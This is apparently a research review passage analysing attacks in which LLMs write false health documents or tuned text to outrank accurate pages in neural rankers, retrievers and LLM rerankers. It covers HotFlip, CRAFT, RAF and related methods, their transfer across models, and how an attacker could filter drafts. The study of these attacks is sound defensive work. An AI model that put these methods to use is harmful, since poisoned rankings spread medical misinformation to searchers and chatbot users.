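The most important missing control is a set of accurate documents written by GPT-4o for the same queries in the same way. If those also outranked 95% of the helpful human-written pages, the study would have shown that the rankers favour LLM text written for the query, whether true or false. An attacker would still benefit, but so would a health agency that published accurate pages written this way. If the accurate documents scored much lower, the false claims, or the persuasive style that comes with them, would be raising the false documents' scores. The fact-inversion results make the first outcome more likely, since reversing a page's facts seems to change its score very little.

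The small pools may also make the rates higher than they would be on the web. A document that outscores 95% of accurate pages will usually come first or second against nine of them. Against 200 accurate and relevant pages, about ten would rank above it, and it would miss the first page of results. For 2021, the assessors judged only pages that at least one system in the TREC evaluation had placed in its top 20, so the competition was not especially weak. But the researchers then chose among the judged pages by correctness and credibility, and the pages with the best human grades do not necessarily score highest with MonoT5 or an embedding model.

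The rankers only reordered these pools, so the study did not test whether a false document would get through the first stage of a search over a billion pages. Most teams in the 2021 track used BM25 for that stage, and BM25 was not among the four rankers. A document written for a query will probably repeat its words and do reasonably well with BM25, but the study did not measure this. It also left out LLM rerankers, which is a bigger gap because a large LLM may have learned in training that a treatment doesn't work. If that affected how it ordered the results, these rates would not apply to it.

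The two sets also had only 22 and 27 questions. The documents for each question are not independent tests, since a question that is easy to attack will produce several successes. Amirshahi and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 74.1% to 100% for GPT-4.1's 88.9% on the 27 questions with nothing to read. Help-defeat rates close to 100% probably vary less than that, but small differences, such as the one between Liar and the few-shot variants, may well be due to chance.

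Finally, GPT-4o wrote the documents, judged their stance and decided whether they looked adversarial. If it tends to read its own ambiguous documents as taking the stance it intended, the stance alignment figures are too high. Amirshahi and colleagues graded chatbot answers with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, so that one model family would not do both the writing and the grading. Its grades agreed closely with those of GPT-4o-mini, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 for the 2020 questions and 0.82 for 2021. LLMs from different families can therefore mostly agree on which side of a medical question a text takes, and the stance figures in the attack study are probably not far off. The detection figures are less certain because they come from one model that looked for signs of deception in its own writing, and a detector built for the purpose might flag many more of the documents.

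## What transfers: the method, the text or the harm

GPT-4o wrote most of the false documents in the few-shot prompting study, but Bigdeli and colleagues also ran part of the experiment with a small DeepSeek model. These results are their main evidence that the attack transfers between model families. The DeepSeek model's documents ranked about as high as GPT-4o's, but on the COVID-19 questions fewer than a third of them expressed the intended false position. Whether the attack transferred therefore depends on whether transfer requires only a high ranking or also the intended false position.

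### Five meanings of transfer

At least five different things can carry over, and each needs its own test.

| What carries over | What changes | What a test has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure (method portability) | The writing model | Whether the new model accepts the prompt and returns a document |
| The high rank | The writing model | The help-defeat rate of the new model's documents |
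| The falsehood | The writing model | Their stance alignment |
| One finished text | The target ranker | The same document's rank with each ranker |
| The pattern in the examples | The topic | Rank and stance on questions the examples don't cover |

An attack can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, an LLM may accept the prompt and write a page that ranks first but gives the correct answer.

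The study shows that finished texts transfer among its four rankers, since all four scored the same documents. On the COVID-19 questions, the DeepSeek model's documents had mean help-defeat rates above 94.9% with every ranker, so each ranker preferred the helpful page in at most 5.1% of comparisons. Even if no two rankers ever preferred it in the same comparison, that adds up to at most 20.4%, so the same document beat the same helpful page with all four rankers in at least 79.6% of comparisons. This result doesn't show whether the texts transfer to other types of ranker, or why these four agree.

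The evidence for transfer between topics is limited to health questions. In the other-query variant, the examples come from "unrelated" questions, but every question in the 2020 collection is about COVID-19. If the examples came from the same collection, a page about vitamin D and COVID-19 could have served as an example for a question about a vaccine and COVID-19. The 2021 questions are more varied, but they are all medical. Bigdeli and colleagues did not test whether health examples help an LLM write false pages about other subjects, such as elections or consumer products.

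### The argument for portability

The paper argues that the attack transfers across model families because it needs only prompts and an attacker can therefore run it with any capable LLM.

The first step is true, but the next holds only if "capable" means that the LLM will write the document rather than refuse, follow the pattern in the examples and produce a false answer to a new question. The conclusion follows if "transfers" means only that an attacker can try the procedure with another LLM. To conclude that the procedure will work about as well, we must also assume that different LLMs respond similarly to the same prompt, which black-box access doesn't establish.

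Refusals are the most obvious way for the premise to fail. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent the same biology research prompts to several LLMs. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of them, while DeepSeek R1 refused none. Reframing the prompts raised DeepSeek R1's refusal rate to as much as 31.1%, and that of Amazon's Nova Pro from 0.6% to as much as 86.7%. These results show how differently LLMs can respond to an identical prompt, but the rates don't apply directly to misinformation, because developers probably guard against dangerous biology more strictly than against bad health advice.

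An LLM can also comply without doing what the prompt asked. *DeflectBench* (2026) had four LLMs write text containing rhetorical fallacies. When the models that refused most often did comply, they produced the wrong fallacy about half the time. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) compared Kimi 2.6, Qwen3.5-397B, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro to choose a model for writing documents that support specific false conclusions. It gave all four the same instructions and examined, among other things, how coherently each had worked in the false conclusion. Some of the outputs had problems.

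Differences in what LLMs know can interfere with transfer. The other-query variant doesn't tell the LLM which answer is false, so an LLM that has learned the wrong answer may reverse it and produce an accurate page. An LLM that has learned the right answer very well may return to it even when the prompt asks for the opposite.

### Results with the second writing model

Bigdeli and colleagues describe the second writing model as a DeepSeek-R1 variant with 14.8 billion parameters. They ran it with the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and tested only the other-query variant and the Liar attack.

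With the other-query variant, mean help-defeat rates were above 94.9% for 2020 and between 93.4% and 99.6% for 2021, depending on the ranker. The high rank therefore carried over to the new model, but the falsehood did so much less well, as the stance figures show. "Unflagged" is the share of documents that GPT-4o did not mark as adversarial.

| Questions | Measure | GPT-4o, other-query | DeepSeek, other-query | GPT-4o, Liar | DeepSeek, Liar |
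|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 (2020) | Stance alignment | 67.9% | 31.1% | Near 100% | 35.2% |
| COVID-19 (2020) | Unflagged | 82.9% | 97.9% | Below 50% | 87.6% |
| General health (2021) | Stance alignment | 85.2% | 75.1% | Near 100% | 74.7% |
| General health (2021) | Unflagged | 94.3% | 96.5% | 83.4% | 92.6% |

Liar states the false position outright, so the LLM doesn't have to guess it, but the DeepSeek model still expressed that position in only 35.2% of its COVID-19 documents, about the same as with the other-query variant. Bad guesses therefore can't be the main reason for the model's low stance alignment.

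Open refusals can't explain much of it either, at least for the other-query variant. A refusal would probably rank below all the helpful pages. If so, a mean help-defeat rate above 94.9% means that at most 5.1% of the documents were refusals. Most of the failures must have been pages that stayed on topic and ranked well but didn't make the false claim.

The smaller DeepSeek model may have written fewer falsehoods about COVID-19 partly because it knew more about the topic. Amirshahi and colleagues asked a larger model from the same series, with 32 billion parameters, the same health questions without giving it anything to read. It answered 86.3% of the COVID-19 questions correctly but only 63.0% of the general ones. The series therefore seems to know more about COVID-19, but the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did about equally well on both sets, yet GPT-4o also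 wrote fewer falsehoods about COVID-19 when it had to work from examples. Safety training aimed at COVID-19 misinformation could produce the same pattern. The Claude system prompt may also have made the DeepSeek model more cautious, and the study did not test the model without it.

The difference between the writing models on COVID-19 is probably not due to chance. Even if we pessimistically assume that all the documents on a given question succeed or fail together, which leaves only 22 independent tests in the 2020 set, the difference between 67.9% and 31.1% is about 2.6 standard errors. On the same assumption, the difference for general health, between 85.2% and 75.1%, is slightly less than one standard error and could easily be noise.

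Bigdeli and colleagues conclude that attackers can use smaller or open models "without significant compromise in effectiveness". That is a fair description of the rankings, but not of how well the COVID-19 documents worked as misinformation. They also credit the DeepSeek model with "even greater undetectability", because 97.9% of its COVID-19 documents passed unflagged. But most of those documents did not make the false claim. An attacker needs documents that are both false and unflagged. At most 31.1% of the DeepSeek model's COVID-19 documents can have been both, compared with at least 50.8% of GPT-4o's.

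### Rank and falsehood together

An attacker needs documents that are both false and highly ranked. The paper reports the two rates separately, but together they limit how often both can have occurred. Let *h*ⱼ be the help-defeat rate of document *j*, and let *s*ⱼ be 1 if the document expresses the false position and 0 if it doesn't. The joint success rate *J* is the average of *s*ⱼ*h*ⱼ, which is the mean help-defeat rate if documents without the falsehood count as zero. If *a* is the mean help-defeat rate and *b* is the stance alignment, then

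$$\max(0,\; a+b-1)\;\le\; J\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

The upper limit holds because *s*ⱼ*h*ⱼ can't be larger than either factor. For the lower limit, (1 − *s*ⱼ)(1 − *h*ⱼ) is never negative, so *s*ⱼ*h*ⱼ is at least *s*ⱼ + *h*ⱼ − 1, and averaging over all the documents gives *a* + *b* − 1.

For the DeepSeek model on COVID-19, *a* is at least 0.949 and *b* is 0.311, so *J* is between 26.0% and 31.1%. About 60 of the 193 documents expressed the false position. The shortfall in rank was equivalent to at most about 10 documents. Even if all of it fell on those 60, the equivalent of about 50 full successes would remain.

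The same calculation gives the following ranges for all four cases. They are derived from the paper's reported averages and are not its own results. The calculation for GPT-4o uses the paper's 93.2% average across rankers, and the one for the DeepSeek model uses the lowest figure the paper gives for any ranker.

| Writing model and questions | Mean help-defeat rate | Stance alignment | Joint success |
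|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, COVID-19 | 93.2% | 67.9% | 61.1–67.9% |
| DeepSeek, COVID-19 | 94.9% | 31.1% | 26.0–31.1% |
| GPT-4o, general health | 93.2% | 85.2% | 78.4–85.2% |
| DeepSeek, general health | 93.4% | 75.1% | 68.5–75.1% |

On COVID-19, the DeepSeek model was at best about half as successful as GPT-4o, even though its documents ranked at least as high.

The documents without the falsehood also ranked high. They made up 68.9% of the DeepSeek model's COVID-19 documents, so even if they account for the whole 5.1% shortfall in rank, they outranked 92.6% of the helpful pages on average (1 − 0.051/0.689). They partly make up for the study's lack of a control group of accurate LLM-written pages, though some may have been neutral or vague rather than accurate. Their results strongly suggest that the high rank came from how the LLM wrote about the query, and that the false claim contributed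 little or nothing.

Low stance alignment may not be much of an obstacle to a patient attacker. If each draft has a 31.1% chance of containing the falsehood, an attacker who reads the drafts and discards the failures needs about 3.2 drafts for each usable one. This works only if the chance is similar for every question, and the paper gives only the average. An average of 31% could also mean that the model wrote the falsehood every time for about seven of the 22 questions and never for the other 15, in which case more drafts would not help with those 15.

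Whether a highly ranked falsehood does harm also depends on the reader. Amirshahi and colleagues gave six chatbots neutrally worded questions along with the study's other-query documents, presumably those by GPT-4o. The chatbots answered only 15–25% of the general health questions correctly. Since 14.8% of GPT-4o's documents on those questions didn't express the false position, the chatbots seem to have followed nearly all the documents that did. On COVID-19, 32.1% of the documents lacked the falsehood, but the chatbots were right 42–74% of the time, depending on the chatbot, so they must have rejected some of the false documents. The harm carried over to COVID-19 much less than the high rank did, both because fewer documents were false and because the chatbots were harder to mislead.

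### What two models can show about families

The study's second model family is hard to identify. According to DeepSeek's model card, its R1-Distill models are other developers' open models, fine-tuned on text generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. On its page *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B* (2025), the hosting company Featherless lists one with exactly 14.8 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The study's "DeepSeek" model is therefore probably a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's outputs, although Bigdeli and colleagues don't confirm this. In their 2026 follow-up, *Led to Mislead*, they fine-tuned a similar model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and named the result after its base model, Llama.

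Models in a family can share pretraining data or habits from later training. If pretraining data defines the family, the second model probably represents Qwen. If later training does, it may represent DeepSeek, with some influence from Anthropic's system prompt. Either way, it is a different model from GPT-4o, so the study shows that the procedure doesn't depend on OpenAI's models. It can't show which features of a family make the attack succeed or fail.

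One model can be a reasonable guide to the rest of its family, at least on refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance vary less within families than between them, even over several generations. One measure of excessive refusal rose only from 6.6% in Llama 2 7B to 8.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. But if families differ consistently, results from two are a poor basis for predicting a third. A family that refuses more often than either GPT-4o or the DeepSeek model could stop the attack at the first step.

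### Tests with newer writing models

OpenAI and DeepSeek have both since replaced the models in the study. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence on whether newer models are willing to argue for false claims. It simulated small social networks of LLM agents, in which one agent had to promote an invented claim through messages and articles, using ten LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. When asked about the claims directly, the LLMs accepted at most 9.1% of them. After ten rounds in the network, the other agents' acceptance rate was between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the LLM and on which agents could message each other. The promoting agent apparently ran on the same LLM as the rest, so all ten LLMs were probably willing to argue for a false claim at least some of the time. But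 this was an easier test than COVID-19 treatments, because the claims were about things that don't exist, so the LLMs had no correct answer to fall back on and there was no accurate page to outrank.

In *VerTox*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, a query and the top-ranked page, and asked it for a misleading version. Averaged over eight datasets, the new document ranked first on 49–66% of queries for each of five rankers that the attacker had no access to. However, in the one example they examined, Qwen3-8B mostly kept the true evidence and added false claims to it. This resembles the DeepSeek result, where the text ranked high but the falsehood was incomplete, although one example can't show how common the problem is. The new document may also have ranked well partly because the original page was already first. The top page can differ between rankers,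 so the experiment doesn't show that the same text would fool all five.

*VerTox* also fine-tuned three smaller LLMs, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with rewards for outscoring the original page and for contradicting it. With every ranker, documents from each of the three ranked first more often than those from the prompted Qwen3-8B. They ranked first on 74–89% of queries with four rankers and on 58–68% with the fifth, a cross-encoder built on Llama. The results were fairly similar across the three families, so the ability to write high-ranking text is probably not specific to one of them. But this method requires the writing model's weights. The reward also favoured any contradiction of the original page, so the attacker didn't choose which falsehood the document would contain.

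By 2026, the few-shot study's lead author had become less confident in prompting alone. *Led to Mislead* argues that prompting with few or no examples gives results that "vary in quality and effectiveness across queries", so it fine-tunes the writing model instead.

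## Why one text can score highly with different rankers

The four rankers in the few-shot prompting study mostly ranked the same false documents above accurate pages. This is a little surprising, because separately trained neural networks usually differ greatly in their internal calculations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains how one input can still fool several models. It argues that attacks that change a model's input can carry over to other models, but attacks that change its internal representation, the list of numbers the model computes from the input before producing its output, generally can't.

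### Two networks that compute the same function

Suppose network A turns an input *x* into a representation φ(*x*), a vector of *H* numbers, and combines it with a fixed vector of weights *w* to get a score:

$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

Network B computes the same scores in a different way. Its representation is φ_B(*x*) = *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*), where *Q* is an invertible matrix such as a rotation, and its weights are *w*_B = *Q*ᵀ*w*. The two differences cancel out:

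$$w_B\cdot\phi_B(x) = w^{\top}Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

This holds for every input, including one that an attacker has edited, so an edit that raises A's score raises B's by the same amount.

Now suppose the attacker could reach inside the networks and add a vector δ to each representation. A's score would rise by *w* · δ, but B's would rise by

$$w_B\cdot\delta = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot\delta = w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

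These amounts are equal for every δ only if the rotation leaves the weights unchanged (*w*ᵀ*Q* = *w*ᵀ), which an arbitrary rotation won't do.

A 90-degree rotation in two dimensions shows the difference. Let A's weights be (1, 0), so that its score is the first of the two numbers. A page with the representation (3, 4) scores 3. If *Q* is a quarter turn anticlockwise, B represents the same page as (4, −3) and has the weights (0, −1), so it also scores the page 3. An edit to the page that moves A's representation to (5, 4) moves B's to (4, −5), and both scores rise to 5. If the attacker instead adds (2, 0) directly to each representation, A's becomes (5, 4) and scores 5, while B's becomes (6, −3) and still scores 3. If *Q* were a half turn, the same addition would lower B's score to 1.

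Gupta and colleagues also work out the average case, in which *Q* is a random rotation or reflection and the attacker picks the δ that raises A's score the most. Let *R* be the change in B's score divided by the change in A's. *R* is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages zero, and its average size is

$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For vectors of 768 numbers, as in many models built on BERT, this is about 0.03, so B's score changes by about 3% as much as A's, and half the time in the wrong direction. By their bound, the chance that even 20% of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below one in two million. Almost every random rotation in 768 dimensions has nearly the same effect as a quarter turn, which is an extreme case in two dimensions, where the average is 64%.

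They tested the idea on ten image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random seeds, each about 95% accurate. They searched for a single pattern that would make the classifiers assign a particular wrong class to 20 images of one class. When they added the pattern to the pixels, it fooled new classifiers about as often as the original ones, or slightly less often. When they added it to the numbers in an inner layer, it worked on the original classifiers but mostly failed on new ones. Stronger patterns worked better on the original classifiers but didn't transfer any better, and building a pattern on up to seven classifiers at once didn't seem to help either. Patterns added to the earliest layer they tried did occasionally transfer, perhaps because the classifiers' representations had not yet diverged much.

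An attacker who publishes a web page can only change a ranker's input. Even EMPRA, which shifts sentence vectors, has to turn the result back into words. Different internals alone therefore don't protect a ranker. But the proof covers only networks whose scores match each other on every input. Liu and colleagues found when they tested PAT that real rankers' scores differ even when the rankers differ only in their random seed. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

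### Rankers that are similar but not identical

The mathematics can still help if rankers are only roughly alike. This subsection's argument is not from Gupta and colleagues, and none of the experiments below was designed to test it.

Suppose a false page *d′* beats an accurate page *d* by a margin *m* with ranker A:

$$m = s_A(q,d') - s_A(q,d) > 0$$

Suppose ranker A scores a false page higher than an accurate one by *m*. On the same scale, ranker B's scores differ by *m* + *e*, where *e* is the disagreement between the two rankers about this pair. If *e* is smaller in size than *m*, then *m* + *e* is positive and B also ranks the false page higher. For example, if A gives the false page 0.85 and the accurate page 0.70, *m* is 0.15. If *e* is −0.10, the false page still leads by 0.05 with B. If A had given the false page only 0.71, the same disagreement would have put it 0.09 behind with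 B.

Two rankers are more likely to give similar scores if they were trained on the same data, such as MS MARCO, with the same kind of loss. A page written for the query may also outscore ordinary web pages by a margin larger than most disagreements between rankers, which would explain why the four rankers in the few-shot study agreed so often.

Text that an attacker tunes on ranker A is a different case, because the tuning favours texts that A happens to overrate. Split each ranker's score into a part *g* that the two rankers share and a part *u* that is peculiar to each:

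$$s_A = g + u_A, \qquad s_B = g + u_B$$

If the attacker tries many texts and keeps the one that A scores highest, that text will tend to have both a high *g* and a high *u*_A. Only *g* carries over. If the parts are independent and roughly normally distributed, the expected gain with B is a fraction ρ of the gain with A, where

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)+\mathrm{Var}(u_A)}$$

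The value of ρ depends on which texts the attacker tries. The rankers probably agree on a lot when they score fluent pages about the query, because they were trained on similar text. Their training gives little reason to expect agreement on strings of unrelated words. With invented ρ values of 0.8 for fluent pages and 0.05 for word strings, a 10-point gain with A would correspond to a gain with B of 8 points for fluent pages and half a point for word strings.

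Text that nobody tuned on a ranker avoids this loss altogether, because it wasn't selected to suit A's peculiarities. Tuned text should keep more of its effect when the attacker chooses among natural sentences and when the rankers were trained similarly.

### Passages built from gradients

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, tested an extreme case of tuning, in which the attacker wants a few planted passages to turn up for as many queries as possible. HotFlip starts with a 50-token passage and a cluster of similar queries. At each step it picks a random position in the passage, uses the retriever's gradient to shortlist 100 replacement tokens, tries each one, and keeps the best if it brings the passage closer to the queries. One passage can take up to 5,000 steps, or 500,000 trials, and ends up as a string of unrelated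 words.

Adversarial passages can be very effective on the retriever they were built for. Ten of them, planted among 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, reached the top 20 for about 97% of test queries with Contriever, an embedding retriever from Meta. In the same study, passages built on each of seven embedding retrievers were tested on the other six, and most of the success rates were 0.0%.

A retriever processes these passages like any other text, so they would have transferred perfectly if the seven retrievers computed the same function. They did not, so the retrievers must score this kind of text very differently, even though all of them are usable search tools. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas suspect that the attack relies too heavily on the source retriever's gradients and that the retrievers represent individual tokens differently.

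Inflated vector length is one example of a peculiarity of a single retriever. These retrievers score a passage by the dot product of its vector and the query's, so at the same angle to the query, a vector five times as long gets five times the score. In their measurements of a version of the attack that used no queries, passages built on Contriever had vectors with an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. Passages built on Dragon+, a newer retriever, had vectors only 8% longer than normal. There is no particular reason to expect an attack that succeeds by inflating vector length in one model to inflate it in another.

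A passage counted as a success only if it ranked in the top 20 out of millions for queries the attacker had not seen, so scores may have risen even where the success rate was 0.0%. The gap between 0.0% and 97% is still very large.

Other tuned documents have transferred much better. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes an attack that tunes documents on Contriever. These documents reached the top ten an average of 64.7% of the time with five other retrievers. The rate was 72.8% for DPR, which has a similar design to Contriever, and 61.4% for ColBERTv2, which compares the query and document differently. *RefineRAG* (2026) uses Contriever to guide changes to single words and reports success rates of up to 70% on two other retrievers, though one is a fine-tuned version of Contriever. In *CamoDocs* (2026), token changes tuned on the ANCE retriever had average success rates of 60.8% with Contriever,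 51.2% with Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and 41.0% with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002.

These rates aren't comparable with one another or with the HotFlip results, because the last two depend partly on whether a chatbot believed the retrieved document. But they do show that tuned text can transfer. A likely reason for the difference is that a HotFlip passage has to match a whole cluster of queries and has no coherent meaning, while the other attacks probably keep some readable text about the query next to the tuned words. That text would still add to the document's score with any retriever.

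*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) falls between these results. It found that short tuned fragments hold up less well when used against a different embedding model than when moved to a different position in a text. Most of the models tested remained highly vulnerable even when the researchers scattered the fragment's tokens throughout the text. The fragments therefore seem to work because a model responds to particular tokens, whatever sentence they appear in, and another model may respond to those tokens differently.

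### Natural-sounding text tuned on one LLM

*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) optimizes text to rank highly with an LLM reranker while keeping it readable. Its attack, Rank Anything First (RAF), adds up to 30 tokens to a product description, and the LLM then ranks the product against its competitors. RAF chooses one token at a time. It uses gradients to shortlist 512 candidates, then calculates how much each would help the product's rank and how natural it would sound. It gives more weight to naturalness when the LLM is confident about the next word, and more weight to rank when many words would fit.

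Each experiment used ten random product orders. Without an attack, the average rank should be about 5.5. The table shows average ranks for cameras, and a lower rank is better for the attacker.

| LLM reranker | Text tuned on that reranker | Text tuned on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.54 | 3.49 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Vicuna 7B | 4.03 | 3.32 |
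| GPT-5.1 | Not possible without the weights | 5.76 |

The text lost almost no effectiveness when moved among the small open models. Xing and colleagues compare each result with the 3.37 on Llama, but a better comparison is with text tuned directly on the new model. By that measure, Llama's text was clearly less effective on Mistral, where the directly tuned text reached 2.54. It lost hardly anything on DeepSeek, and on Vicuna it did better than the directly tuned text. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of an earlier Llama model, which may have helped.

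The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which the researchers added in a later version of the paper, is very different. Its average of 5.76 is slightly worse than the 5.5 expected with no attack, so it doesn't show the "*partial* effectiveness" that Xing and colleagues say natural-sounding prompts keep on closed models. The average was similar, at 5.81 across all product types, in a control where they tuned text on Llama only for readability, with no attempt to improve the rank.

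However, the 5.5 figure assumes that an LLM has no preference among the products, and the paper gives no measured starting rank for GPT-5.1. If GPT-5.1 would normally have placed these cameras around seventh, 5.76 would be an improvement. GPT-5.1 is also the only closed model in the test, is much larger than the others, and was trained differently, so the experiment can't show which of these explains its different result.

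RAF's readability requirement also helped on Llama, the source model. Without it, the average rank across all products worsened from 3.69 to 5.01, apparently because the search kept jumping between very different candidates and had trouble settling. The researchers also attribute the good transfer to natural language, since a sentence that is natural for one LLM is natural for the others. They compare RAF with an earlier attack, StealthRank, whose average rank was 5.20 on Llama and between 5.26 and 6.71 on the other open models. This comparison is weaker than it looks because StealthRank had little effect on Llama to begin with, so there was little to transfer.

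StealthRank does illustrate Gupta and colleagues' distinction, though. It tunes continuous vectors inside the model and converts them into words at the end. In one case that Xing and colleagues followed, a book ranked first after 299 rounds of tuning and ninth after 999, although the attack's own measure of success on the vectors had kept improving. The vectors exploited the model's representation, and much of that effect disappeared when StealthRank converted them into words.

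### One writing model against several types of ranker

The broadest test is in *Led to Mislead*, by Bigdeli and colleagues. Their attack, CRAFT, fine-tunes an LLM to write one sentence that raises a passage's ranking when added to it. All the training feedback came from one small cross-encoder, MiniLM. They first trained the LLM to imitate sentences that had produced large gains. Then they showed it pairs of its own sentences, one that had brought a passage into the top ten and one that had just failed to, and trained it to prefer the successful one.

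They then scored the passages with four other rankers: two more cross-encoders, also trained on MS MARCO; the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, used without further training; and RankZephyr, an LLM reranker built on Mistral 7B. MiniLM initially ranked the mid-ranked passages between 51st and 100th, and the bottom passages between 996th and 1,000th. The figures are for the stronger of two writing models, on 200 MS MARCO queries.

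| Ranker | Mid-ranked: any improvement | Mid-ranked: top ten | Bottom: any improvement | Bottom: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (used in training) | 99.4% | 44.5% | 100.0% | 22.2% |
| ELECTRA cross-encoder | 97.7% | 43.1% | 99.8% | 17.0% |
| DistilRoBERTa cross-encoder | 97.6% | 43.1% | 99.5% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 98.5% | 27.6% | 100.0% | 4.6% |
| RankZephyr | 88.7% | 19.0% | 99.6% | 5.6% |

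The attack transfers almost perfectly if any improvement in rank counts as success, but this is a weak measure, especially for the bottom passages. A passage ranked last out of 1,000 can't fall, so almost any change counts as a success. If a ranker shuffled the list at random, a passage from one of the last five places would move up 99.7% of the time. RankZephyr's 99.6% for these passages is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the attack worked.

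The measure is more informative for mid-ranked passages, but it counts a rise of even one place as a success and doesn't reflect how far passages fall when the attack fails. In the same study, the older PAT attack raised 46.8% of mid-ranked passages with MiniLM, but its passages dropped 3.3 places on average.

The top-ten rates, which are more useful, hardly change between cross-encoders, but they fall by more than a third with the embedding model and by more than half with RankZephyr. This pattern would be expected if similar training makes rankers score texts more similarly. But the rankers also differ in type, so the results can't separate the effect of training from the effect of type. RankZephyr may also just be harder to fool. Training a version of CRAFT on RankZephyr's own feedback would show how much of the drop comes from transfer, but nobody did this.

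RankZephyr's procedure may also have contributed. It ranks 20 passages at a time, starting from the bottom of the list and moving up ten places at each step. To reach the top ten, a passage that starts in 75th place has to finish in the top half of each successive group, so a single unfavourable comparison can stop it.

RankZephyr's rate can be much higher than 19.0%. On two sets of TREC queries, 41.1% and 41.9% of mid-ranked passages reached its top ten. The rates for MiniLM, the ranker used in training, were also much higher there, at nearly 80%, so RankZephyr's rate was again about half of MiniLM's.

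Two features of the experiment make the transfer rates less certain. The starting ranks came from MiniLM, and Bigdeli and colleagues note that some of the mid-ranked passages started below 100th place with the other rankers. Others may have started higher, even in the top ten, where they would count as successes even if the edit did nothing. This probably affected few passages, since PRADA's edits had almost no effect on RankZephyr and only 0.3% of the passages edited with PRADA were in RankZephyr's top ten. More seriously, a ranker chooses among CRAFT's drafts, and the paper doesn't make clear which ranker did this in the transfer tests. If it was the ranker being tested, the rates overstate how well a finished text transfers.

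The researchers ran earlier attacks through the same tests. These are the shares of mid-ranked passages that reached the top ten on MS MARCO.

| Attack | MiniLM | ELECTRA | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | RankZephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle-BERT | 12.9% | 18.1% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| IDEM | 32.1% | 30.7% | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| EMPRA | 43.5% | 42.9% | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| AttChain | 34.5% | 34.7% | 23.2% | 15.9% |
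| CRAFT | 44.5% | 43.1% | 27.6% | 19.0% |

Brittle-BERT transferred well to another cross-encoder, so gradients don't always produce text that works on only one model. Unlike a HotFlip passage, its trigger targets a single query and often includes words from it, which any ranker is likely to score highly. With RankZephyr, though, it kept only 5% of its top-ten rate. IDEM and EMPRA kept about 30%, and AttChain and CRAFT, which have large LLMs write the text, kept 46% and 43%. CRAFT fine-tunes its LLM on a ranker's feedback, while AttChain only prompts its LLM. The fine-tuning raised the success rate on every ranker tested but didn't noticeably change how well the text transferred.

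Feedback from a weak ranker can be enough to train an attack that fools stronger ones. In *VerTox*, Huang and colleagues trained their writing models on feedback from SimLM, the weakest retriever in their study. The resulting false documents fooled all five target rankers, even though these were better than SimLM at finding relevant documents. If an attack works through preferences that most rankers share, feedback from a weak ranker can be as useful for training as feedback from a strong one, and a more accurate ranker is not necessarily safer.

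An attack that fools an embedding retriever may still fail when a second model reranks the results. *SentAttack* (2026) took documents that had fooled embedding retrievers and passed the candidate lists to a neural reranker. The reranker placed at most 13.5% of these documents in the top tenth of the list. A random order would have placed 10% there, though the paper takes the result as evidence that the attack remains effective. The unedited documents might have done worse than random, so the attack may have had some effect, but probably not much.

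### Attacks without the query or the ranker

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, restrict the attacker further. Their attacker doesn't know the query, the retriever or the rest of the collection, and can only add ten tokens to the end of a document. The attacker also wants to hide the document from searchers, which is the reverse of the usual aim.

The attack uses a small Qwen model as a surrogate. An LLM first writes several queries that the document might answer. The attack then alternates between changing the added tokens to push the document away from the closest of these queries and changing the queries to bring them back towards the document. This is meant to produce tokens that move the document away from its whole topic, so that the attack depends less on the exact wording of a real query.

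The researchers tested it on seven retrievers built from language models, with questions on economics, psychology, biology and robotics. For comparison, they also prompted an LLM to write text that would make the document harder to find, this time giving it the real query. The table shows average recall, the share of correct documents that each retriever placed in its top 50.

| Retriever | No attack | Tuned tokens | LLM-written text |
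|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct | 44.2% | 37.5% | 49.4% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 42.8% | 40.5% | 46.2% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 35.4% | 43.7% |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 41.9% | 39.9% | 45.9% |
| Jina Embeddings v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% | 45.7% |
| Granite Embedding R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.2% |

The tuned tokens had modest effects on six retrievers and almost none on Qwen3-Embedding. The largest drop, 6.7 points, was for Qwen1.5-7B, a larger model from the same generation as the surrogate. Sharing a developer with the surrogate did not ensure that the attack transferred, since Alibaba also made Qwen3-Embedding. The researchers suggest that Alibaba may have trained Qwen3-Embedding to resist added text, but they have no direct evidence of this.

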